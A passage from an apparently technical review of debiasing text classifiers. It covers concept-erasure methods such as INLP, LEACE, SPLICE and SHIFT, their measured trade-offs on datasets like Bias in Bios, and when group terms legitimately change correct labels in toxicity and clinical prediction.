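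Liu and colleagues then produced this bias deliberately, using a Twitter dialect dataset with labels for each tweet's mood ("happy" or "sad") and its author's race, inferred from dialect. The training set had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of white and Black authors, but 80% of the white authors' tweets were happy and 80% of the Black authors' tweets were sad. The resulting classifier mislabelled 63% of Black authors' happy tweets as sad, compared with 21% of white authors' happy tweets.

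The same problem appears when classifiers predict occupations from biographies. Even after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the share of women in an occupation and the gender gap in how often a classifier recognised it.

### Representations and probes

A neural classifier converts a text x into a list of numbers h(x), called its internal representation, and the last layer computes the label from these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some other property, such as gender, from the same numbers. A linear probe for gender computes w · h(x) + b and predicts "woman" if the result is positive and "man" if it is negative. The vector w is the direction in the representation that the probe uses to predict gender.

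An accurate probe shows that the representation contains information about gender, but not that the classifier uses this information, because the last layer may ignore it. The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with gender. For example, if most nurses in the data are women, the probe can use signs of nursing to help predict gender.

Concept erasure edits a model's internal representation h(x) so that probes cannot predict gender or race from it. It needs a group label for each training text but no rewritten texts, so it can be used for dialect and other cues that nobody knows how to swap.

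### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a main classifier c and a probe p share one representation. The probe learns to predict the group z as well as it can. Meanwhile, the representation and the main classifier learn to minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(p(h(x)), z),

averaged over the training texts. Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and λ sets how much hiding the group counts. The minus sign rewards the representation for making the probe's loss larger.

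Developers often implement this with a gradient-reversal layer between the representation and the probe. The layer passes numbers forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the corrections that training sends back from the probe. Training then adjusts the representation to make the probe less accurate. Liu and colleagues used this technique to train a layer that weights each word, giving low weights to words that reveal the author's group. Their classifiers became fairer and slightly more accurate.

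Adversarial training gives no exact guarantee that the demographic group has been erased. At best, it shows that one particular probe was failing when training stopped. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg (2018), who found that other classifiers with the same architecture could often still extract the group from a representation that seemed to hide it.

### Iterative null-space projection

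Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, works on a representation that a model has already learned. Let w be the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. The projection

P = I − wwᵀ, which gives Px = x − (w · x)w,

subtracts the part of x that lies along w. Afterwards w · Px = 0 for every x, so the probe gives the same answer for every text. The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the probe's null space, hence the name. Another probe may still find gender in what is left, so the method repeats the step:

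1. Train a linear probe to predict the group.
2. Project its direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and continue until no probe does better than always guessing the most common group.
4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the final vectors.

If the loop runs to the end, no linear classifier can predict the group from the training vectors more accurately than by always guessing the most common group. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, data from another source, or subsets of the data such as nurses alone. After 35 rounds on embeddings of words that lean male or female, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

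Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on the Twitter dialect dataset, varying how strongly dialect correlated with mood. They measured the gap between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier recognised a mood correctly.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
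| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

Before erasure, accuracy rises with the skew, which suggests that the test tweets were skewed too and that the classifier predicted mood partly from dialect. If erasure removed only this shortcut, accuracy should fall to about 76%, its level on balanced data. With the strongest skew, accuracy after INLP was 67%, so INLP probably also removed real signs of mood.

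Researchers most often test erasure on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies compiled by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, according to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). About 54% of the subjects are men and 30% are professors, according to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026).

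Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP with 300 probes on BERT's representations of these biographies. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the average gender gap (a root mean square over the occupations) fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points. With word counts in place of BERT, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%, so erasure doesn't always reduce accuracy, even on data with the original gender skew.

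### Closed-form linear erasure

Erasing gender may not require many rounds of projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out a single direction, the difference between the gender groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and changed other relations between words less.

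Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all groups have the same average vector, a linear probe can't predict group membership better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for every group. Variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss when the loss is convex (curves upwards, like log loss or squared error). They also proved the converse, that if the group averages differ, some linear probe can beat a constant guess.

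Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance. Suppose the concept has two values, and let μ be the overall average vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and δ the average for women minus the average for men. If Σ has an inverse, the general formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

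The fraction measures how far x lies towards the women's side, allowing for correlations between features. The formula subtracts that multiple of δ from x, which moves both groups' averages to μ.

LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no linear predictor of the erased concept can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. Like INLP, it offers no guarantee for nonlinear classifiers, new data or subgroups. It needs no training loop and removes only one direction for a two-valued concept. RLACE, an earlier method, trains a projection adversarially against a linear probe. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, RLACE came close to complete erasure but took about 100 times as long as LEACE.

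On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the average gender gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points. The refitted classifier probably used gender cues that remained within individual occupations.

More extensive retraining can undo debiasing too. In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that stereotypes removed from BERT by another method came back when they trained the model further for sentiment classification. This fits the earlier finding that swapping during pre-training did little for occupation classifiers trained afterwards.

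### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how erasure can go wrong. Suppose each biography is a point whose first coordinate represents the job (positive for nurses, negative for professors) and whose second represents gender (positive for women, negative for men). The task direction is e₁ = (1, 0) and the gender direction is e₂ = (0, 1). Female nurses at (1, 1) and male professors at (−1, −1) each make up 40% of the data. Male nurses at (1, −2.5) and female professors at (−1, 2.5) each make up 10%.

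A probe could predict gender perfectly from the second coordinate alone, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Pointing the probe along (0.6, 0.8) also gives perfect accuracy, but puts every point at a distance of 1.4. Maximising the distance to the nearest points, called the margin, therefore favours the slanted direction, which depends partly on the job.

Projecting out w = (0.6, 0.8) gives

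Pe₁ = (0.64, −0.48), with squared length 0.64, and
Pe₂ = (−0.48, 0.36), with squared length 0.36.

The projection removes 36% of the task direction's squared length and 64% of the gender direction's. What remains of both lies along (0.8, −0.6), so a single number, the position along that line, depends on both job and gender. The table shows this number for each group, and the corresponding number after LEACE.

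| Group | Share | Original position | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Male nurses | 10% | (1, −2.5) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Female professors | 10% | (−1, 2.5) | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Male professors | 40% | (−1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Before INLP, a fair classifier that uses only the first coordinate gives all nurses a score of 1. After the round of INLP, it gives female nurses 0.16 and male nurses 1.84. A woman with weaker signs of nursing, at (0.5, 1), would drop from 0.5 to −0.16 and be classified as a professor. The women's average on the remaining line is −0.3 and the men's is 0.3, so a second round would find gender again, and projecting it out would remove the only remaining dimension.

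LEACE equalises the averages. The value is 0.5 for 80% of women and −2.0 for the other 20%, so their average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2.0) = 0, and the men's average is also zero. A linear probe trained with a convex loss can therefore do no better than a constant guess. The rule "guess woman if the number is positive" is still right for 80% of people, which is consistent with LEACE's guarantee because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. The 20% for whom the rule fails are four times as far from zero, so they cancel out the other 80% in the loss.

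A nonlinear classifier could recover everyone's gender, since all four values differ. Even a linear one could do so among nurses alone, where women are at 0.5 and men at 2.0. Noise would also mix up the jobs more easily, because the typical cases, female nurses and male professors, started 2 apart on the job axis and are now only 1 apart on the remaining line. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions and are less tidy, but the slanted probe does not depend on there being only two.

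### The case against probe-based removal

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a general version of this result. The proof favours the probe by assuming that the task and the concept have separate features and that the concept's features predict it perfectly. It also assumes that the task features happen to separate the concept for the points closest to the ideal probe's boundary. Under these conditions, a margin-maximising probe always gives some weight to the task features.

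If the probe relies partly on task features, the first projection in iterative nullspace projection (INLP) either mixes concept and task features or damages the task features, and later rounds can't repair this. Each further round usually shortens the vectors, so enough rounds may leave nothing. For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues proved that the probe can fail to distinguish a representation that contains a concept such as gender from one that doesn't, even though the first gives the main classifier a larger margin. Under some further assumptions, training favours the representation that contains the concept.

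To measure the damage, they define a spuriousness score. Take the minority groups, in which the usual association fails, such as male nurses and female professors. If a classifier f has accuracy A(f) on these groups and a classifier that ignores the concept has accuracy A*, the score is

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f)/A*|.

If A(f) is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. The score should be read together with overall accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random would get |1 − 50/80| = 0.375 without using the concept.

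Their INLP experiments started from clean classifiers, which didn't use the concept, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. They used four tasks:

- In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the concept to remove was sentence length.
- In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts the other and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never".
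- In one Twitter dataset, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept was the author's gender.
- In the Twitter dialect dataset, the task was sentiment and the concept was the author's race.

The experiments varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no association) to 99%. On the synthetic task, each label was perfectly predictable from its own features, yet INLP reduced the main classifier to random guessing (50% accuracy) within 20 rounds at every strength of association. This happened sooner when the association was stronger. In every setting with an association, accuracy fell to the guessing level on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on both Twitter tasks.

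Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On the synthetic task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to fall around the seventh round. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP began. The clean classifier had started to use the concept that INLP was meant to remove, much like the fair classifier in the worked example.

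Adversarial training did little better. On MultiNLI it lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training, but the score stayed well above zero. On the two Twitter tasks it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training raised its score.

The total collapse under INLP is partly due to the set-up. Kumar and colleagues kept the main classifier fixed in these tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer after projection. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned the text encoder for each of the three real tasks, which may concentrate the task information in a few directions that are easy to destroy. On Bias in Bios, with an encoder that had not been fine-tuned and a new last layer, INLP with 300 probes lowered accuracy by less than six points. The finding that a clean classifier can become biased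 is harder to attribute to the set-up, because a method that targets only the concept should not change such a classifier.

As an alternative, Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual data augmentation when good swapped texts are available. Training on both the original and swapped texts doesn't rely on a probe, but it only covers the cues that differ between them.

### Erasure when task and group are associated

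LEACE avoids the slanted probe by using averages, but it can't avoid the association itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that linear erasure faces a forced choice whenever the task and the group are associated. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose erasure succeeded so well that, within each job, men and women had the same average vector. Call these averages m₁ for nurses and m₀ for professors. If a share π₁ of women and a share π₀ of men are nurses, then

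average for women − average for men = (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

In the worked example, π₁ − π₀ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Hiding gender across the whole dataset as well requires the left side to be zero. Since π₁ − π₀ is not zero, m₁ must then equal m₀, so no linear probe can predict the job either. An eraser must therefore remove the linear task signal, leave gender readable within jobs, or leave it readable across the dataset.

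LEACE hides gender across the whole dataset, while a variant proposed by He and colleagues hides it among examples with the same task label. In the worked example, the variant would remove only the second coordinate and leave the job untouched. Gender could then be guessed only from the job, with 80% accuracy. They tested both methods on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, so the size of the effect in text is unknown, but the algebra applies to any vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in their classification experiments, training each INLP probe on members of a single class.

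Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, trained BERT to recognise professors in samples of Bias in Bios with an increasingly strong link between being a professor and being a man, then tested it on biographies without that link. As the link grew stronger, erasing gender with LEACE also removed more of the covariance between the representation and the job. Their own method, SPLICE, removes the same gender direction but keeps this covariance fixed. Its advantage over LEACE grew as the link strengthened, in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

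Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the last layer is a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights. This is because the information lost depends on which direction an eraser removes, and all erasers of this kind have to remove the same one. SPLICE therefore has an advantage over LEACE only when the last layer stays fixed or is retrained with such a penalty.

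These experiments concern evidence about jobs that is lost when gender is erased. Holstege and colleagues also studied gender information that is correct. "Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, whereas "plumber" suggests a man only by stereotype. They scored occupations for both factual and stereotypical gender, and measured how each score affected the odds that a Llama model would continue a sentence with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise multiplied the odds by 3.98 for the stereotype score and by 19.02 for the factual score.

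After LEACE, the stereotype figure was 0.88, close to the neutral value of 1, but the factual figure had dropped to 7.68. After SPLICE, the stereotype figure was 0.82 and the factual figure was 13.43. The drop in the factual figure is direct evidence for the second premise of the lost-signal worry, that debiasing removes valid group information along with stereotypes. The evidence comes from language models whose last layer stayed fixed, so it doesn't show how much a retrained text classifier would lose. SPLICE didn't preserve the factual effect exactly either, and in Llama 2 7B it raised the figure from 15.71 to 24.27.

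Nonlinear erasers try to remove the information that linear ones leave behind, but the early ones greatly reduced task accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) adjusted their method on Bias in Bios until a classifier could predict gender with only 56.8% accuracy and occupation with 68.5%. Keeping fewer dimensions lowered gender accuracy by another 2.8 points, to 54.0%, but lowered occupation accuracy by 14.3 points, to 54.2%.

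*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that loses much less occupation accuracy than Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues. It trains one network to compress the representation and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version and the gender label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version only needs to carry the remaining information. On BERT's representations of Bias in Bios, when gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, occupation could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept 61% occupation accuracy even with access to the occupation labels, and 56% without them.

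Much of what earlier erasers destroyed therefore had no necessary connection to gender, but some loss is still unavoidable. Simai and colleagues assume in their proof that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, and they note that otherwise erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect. The assumption fails in Bias in Bios, because someone who is a nurse is likely to be a woman.

### A case where erasure helps

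In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested erasure on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. The training biographies covered only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the job perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A probe trained on the training biographies would not make it possible to erase gender without also erasing job, because the two labels are identical in that data.

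Their method, SHIFT, has a person decide what to remove. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features are narrow enough for people to interpret. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate which features contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
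3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same skewed data.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, ideally 50%.

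| Classifier | Job accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to recognise gender. Removing the gender features raised its accuracy on the balanced test by 27 points, and retraining made it as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The job information was already present, and the classifier relied on it once the gender features were removed.

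Human judgement also helped in choosing which features to remove. Marks and colleagues tried removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, a method that requires labels SHIFT doesn't use. Overall job accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the features chosen by hand.

This is strong evidence that erasure can improve performance on new data when the group has no causal effect on the label. But the case is favourable, because there are only two jobs and the association disappears completely at test time. It was also easy to decide which features to remove, since gender plainly has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse.

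Reading features by hand takes time, and larger models have more features to read. CircuitLasso, a successor described in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), selects fewer features and runs much faster than SHIFT, especially on large models. On the same kind of biography test with three language models, its job accuracy was similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, and its predictions matched gender close to 50% of the time.

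## When the group mentioned changes the correct answer

Erasing gender improved the classifier that tells professors from nurses because gender has no bearing on which of the two jobs a biography describes. In toxicity classification, however, the group term can change the correct label. A classifier that ignores it will give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same label and get one of them wrong. The worry that debiasing removes useful signal depends first on such cases existing. How much they matter depends on how common they are and on what counts as the correct label.

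### Causal effect and correlation

Split a text into a group term t and its context c, meaning everything else in the text. Let Y(t, c) be the correct label, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The causal effect of writing "gay" rather than "straight" in the context c is

Y("gay", c) − Y("straight", c).

The effect is 1 in "That's so …" and 0 in "Some people are …". Averaging over many contexts gives an average causal effect.

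A correlation compares different texts instead. It is the toxic share of comments that contain "gay" minus the toxic share of comments that contain "straight", so it also picks up any difference between the contexts in which people use the two words. Write E₁ for an average over the contexts where "gay" occurs and E₂ for an average over the contexts where "straight" occurs. Then

E₁[Y("gay", c)] − E₂[Y("straight", c)] = E₁[Y("gay", c) − Y("straight", c)] + (E₁[Y("straight", c)] − E₂[Y("straight", c)]).

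The first term on the right is the causal effect in contexts where "gay" occurs. The second is the difference between the two sets of contexts, measured with the same word in both.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 comments with "gay" are toxic, as are 10 of the 100 with "straight". If 20 of the 60 are remarks like "That's so gay", replacing "gay" with "straight" in the first 100 comments would leave 40 toxic. The 50-percentage-point difference between the groups is then the sum of a causal effect of 60 − 40 = 20 points and a difference in contexts of 40 − 10 = 30 points. If replacing "straight" with "gay" in the other 100 comments changed none of their labels, the average causal effect over all 200 contexts would be 10 points. With ordinary training, a classifier can learn the whole 50-point difference, while training on swapped copies with unchanged labels teaches it a difference of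 zero.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary for it but not sufficient. In film reviews, "Titanic" may be more common in positive reviews because the film is popular, but replacing it with another title doesn't change the verdict. "Not" may be more common in negative reviews, and removing it from "not good" does change the verdict. But "not" isn't enough to make a review negative, since "not bad" is mild praise, and an average across reviews can hide a lot of this variation between contexts.

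They describe each feature with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label changes when something else replaces the feature, among texts that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label, among texts that have neither.

"Titanic" has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) close to zero, whereas "not" has a high PN and a low PS. Both are averages over contexts, and the title clearly matters in some, such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

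In the invented comments, writing "straight" for "gay" changes the label of 20 of the 60 toxic comments, so the PN of "gay" is about 33%. Writing "gay" in the 90 harmless comments with "straight" makes none of them toxic, so its PS is zero. The word behaves like "not" in a third of the toxic comments and like "Titanic" in the rest, which is why neither "always use it" nor "always ignore it" is a good rule. (Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a PS below 1 spurious to some degree. Their use of the word therefore covers "not" and "gay" even where these words change the correct label.)

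Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each kind of feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to some sentences. The necessary feature was word overlap between the sentences, since changing a shared word often changes the answer. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then erased each one with iterative null-space projection (INLP).

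Erasing the exclamation marks made no significant difference to accuracy. Erasing word overlap caused a large drop on the hardest pairs, which have high overlap but a second sentence that doesn't follow from the first. Kumar and colleagues had shown that INLP does damage when the task and the concept are associated, but the data here were balanced, which makes that a less likely explanation for the drop. But word overlap is also a more complex feature than punctuation, and erasing it may do more harm for that reason alone. None of these tests used group terms.

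After training on balanced data, the exclamation marks became much harder for a probe to detect in the model's representation, but word overlap did not. A model can hardly represent "not good" without also representing "not". Similarly, a group term may remain in a debiased classifier's representation because it is part of something needed to classify correctly, so finding it with a probe doesn't necessarily mean the debiasing failed.

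Whether a group term is necessary also depends on what replaces it. In "I hate women", replacing "women" with "Muslims" leaves the sentence hateful, but replacing it with "oranges" does not. Naming a protected group is therefore necessary for hate speech, even when it doesn't matter which one. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, used this idea to diagnose six BERT classifiers by estimating how necessary and how sufficient "women" and "Muslims" were for each classifier's predictions on plainly hateful sentences.

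In a good hate speech classifier, words that name a group should have high necessity and low sufficiency. In one classifier trained on tweets, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" had 0.29. The classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims and 2% of those about women. Another classifier, trained on the same tweets but with labels for abuse in general, had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 37% of harsh remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

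Swapping one group for another, or replacing every group term with a placeholder, still shows that the text mentions a group. A method that erased any sign of a group being mentioned would remove information needed to apply the definition of hate speech.

### Pairs that deserve different labels

Asymmetric counterfactuals are harder because the correct label depends on which group the text names. Garg and colleagues note that a harmless comment about "black power", a slogan of the movement for Black rights, is more likely to become toxic when it refers to "white power", a slogan of white supremacists. Counterfactual data augmentation would add the "white power" version with the label "harmless". With "That's so gay", it makes the opposite error and labels a harmless counterfactual "toxic".

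In sexism detection, the definition of sexism determines how often swapping gender terms changes the correct label. "Women are too emotional to lead" is sexist. If sexism means prejudice against either sex, "Men are too emotional to lead" is also sexist, and the original label stays correct. If it means only prejudice against women, the swapped sentence needs a different label, as would nearly every other sexist comment in the data once swapped. Park and colleagues kept the original labels when they swapped gender terms in sexist tweets, which amounts to choosing the broader definition.

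Whether two texts that differ only in the group mentioned should get the same output can also depend on what the classifier is used for. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev et al., 2022) gives the example of two biographies that differ only in gender, which an employer should treat alike but a user of a dating site need not.

Dorner and colleagues therefore asked people which pairs of comments deserve equal treatment. They generated the pairs by replacing words, training a model to rewrite mentions of groups, and prompting GPT-3, a large language model, to do the same. Paid online crowdworkers agreed that more than 75% of the pairs deserve the same treatment in toxicity classification. The others may not all be asymmetric counterfactuals, because some rewrites fail. For instance, a word list can turn "white house" into "black house".

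Since human judgements are expensive, Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict whether people would say two versions of a text should get the same score, repeatedly collecting new judgements on the pairs where its predictions were least certain. They then applied counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises different scores for the two versions, only to pairs the classifier predicted people would want scored the same. This is more flexible than a fixed rule about which terms to swap, but the result depends on the opinions of the people who judged the pairs.

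### Requiring equal scores only on harmless comments

Garg and colleagues tried a remedy that takes less work because it uses the existing labels. They applied the logit-pairing penalty only to comments labelled "non-toxic". Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, so its swapped versions should get the same score as the original. But if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular vulnerable group, most swaps will make it harmless, and the scores should differ.

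Restricting the penalty didn't preserve the classifier's sensitivity to identity terms in toxic comments, even though the penalty never applied to them. Replacing one identity term with another in these comments changed the ordinary classifier's score by 0.241 on average. With the restricted penalty at λ = 1, the change was 0.029, not much more than the 0.010 under the full penalty. The classifier had therefore lost almost nine tenths of the difference. Some of that difference was surely spurious, but the classifier had no way to keep the rest.

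This happens because the convolutional networks in this experiment use the same vector for a word in every comment. A penalty on harmless comments therefore pulls the vectors for different group terms together in all comments. With λ = 5, the average similarity between these vectors was 0.81, close to the 0.87 that the full penalty produced. Newer models such as BERT compute a word's vector from its context, so they could in principle separate the two uses of "gay".

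With the full penalty at λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary classifier had caught. One author judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The penalised classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had one. This is the most direct evidence that requiring equal scores discards causal information in toxicity detection, but the sample is small and the judge knew the hypothesis. The other 56 newly missed comments had no asymmetric counterfactual, so their loss needs another explanation.

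The restriction would not be safe even if a network could keep the two kinds of comment apart, because "black power" also appears in harmless comments, where the penalty still applies. In sentiment classification, asymmetric pairs may not fall mainly under one label, so there may be no obvious set of texts to exempt.

### Sex and diagnosis in patient notes

Unlike a toxicity label, which describes the text itself, a diagnosis describes a patient, so changing "she" to "he" in a hospital note has no causal effect on the diagnosis. But the pronoun reveals the patient's sex, which affects the risk of some diseases. This evidence may carry over to new hospitals better than most correlations, because anatomy does not depend on the hospital.

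In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) used records of 46,520 intensive care patients to measure how much performance classifiers lose without information about gender. Women made up 44% of the patients but 61% of the urinary tract infection cases, which implies that the diagnosis was about twice as common among women as among men. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

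To find gendered words, Minot and colleagues ranked every word by frequency, once in the notes about women and once in the notes about men. A word with ranks r₁ and r₂ contributes an amount proportional to

|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1)), with α = 1/3,

to the total divergence between the two lists. They then deleted words from the notes, starting with the largest contributions. High on the list were pronouns, family words such as "husband", and medical words such as "hysterectomy". The first 268 words accounted for 10% of the divergence.

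The scores here are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. Deleting the 268 words lowered the score for predicting a patient's gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The scores for diagnoses fell much less. Even after deletions that removed 70% of the divergence, the scores for most of the ten most common conditions fell by only 5% to 40% of their original value.

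Urinary tract infection was the exception, as the classifier could no longer predict it at all. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences may explain this, but they also note that it was the hardest condition to predict before the deletions, with a score of only 0.23. The deletions also went far beyond pronouns. A word like "hysterectomy" is also medical evidence, so the loss doesn't show how much performance would drop if only the patient's sex were hidden.

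For a simpler classifier trained on 123 conditions, removing half the divergence barely affected performance on most of them, and the losses had little relation to the share of women among the patients. If classifiers relied heavily on sex, the losses should have been largest for the conditions with the most uneven sex balance. Sex is a real cause of some diagnoses, but a patient's note usually contains better evidence.

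The diagnoses and the notes may themselves be biased. Andersson, Salander and colleagues (2008) observe in *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* that men and women often receive different investigations and treatment for no apparent medical reason. It is hard to tell whether this comes from doctors' stereotypes or from patients' different needs and ways of expressing them. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care records, found that doctors wrote more about emotion in notes on women than in notes on men. A classifier trained on such records could learn biological differences between patients as well as doctors' habits.

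### Annotated and intended labels

The same problem is the main objection to using causal effects to guide debiasing. In an ideal experiment, researchers would swap "gay" and "straight" in real comments, show each version to different annotators and compare the labels. This would measure the term's causal effect on the labels annotators give, which may differ from its effect on the labels the developers want.

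Call the first the annotated label, Y, and the second the intended label, Y*. The intended label is what a careful and unprejudiced reader would give under the rule that the classifier is supposed to follow. Since Y = Y* + (Y − Y*),

average effect on Y = average effect on Y* + average effect on the annotators' error, Y − Y*.

Suppose annotators see 100 harmless comments and mark 15 as toxic when they contain "gay" but 5 when they contain "straight". Changing the word has an effect of 10 percentage points on the annotated label and no effect on the intended label. The earlier example also had an average effect of 10 points, all of it due to remarks like "That's so gay". Someone with only the annotated labels would estimate the same effect in both cases, but a fair classifier should keep the difference only in the earlier example.

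Sap and colleagues found that a note about dialect changed how people rated the same tweets, which is good evidence that labels depend on the annotators. Their experiment doesn't measure how much prejudice affects labels for texts with group terms. The estimated effects of "gay" and "black" in the Civil Comments data are also based on people's ratings, so it is unclear how much they reflect prejudice.

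Annotators can also make the opposite mistake. If they miss a coded insult and label it harmless, the measured effect of the group term will be too small. The objection therefore shows that causal analysis can't replace checking the labels, but not that measured effects are generally too large. One way to check the labels is to have people who know the groups well relabel a sample under a clear written rule.

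Even if a feature affects the intended label, law or values may rule out using it to make a decision. Gender has some causal effect on occupation, partly through social expectations, even though changing a pronoun in a biography does not change the person's occupation. But an employer who sorts applicants with a classifier may have a duty to ignore gender.

### Difference awareness in language models

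*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of question. It studies difference awareness, a language model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or a stated value call for it. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups the same.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in total. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers based on facts, and four are normative, with answers based on stated values.

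| Benchmark | Type | Example of a difference to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | One country has a larger share of Christians than another |
| Occupation | Descriptive | One group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | Descriptive | A synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews |
| Asylum | Descriptive | One religious group has a stronger claim to asylum because of persecution |
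| Harmful assumptions | Normative | It is worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion than to assume it of a man with a briefcase |
| Harmful phrases | Normative | A joke about poverty is more harmful about Africans than about Europeans |
| Affirmative action | Normative | An underrepresented group should get extra help to enter a job |
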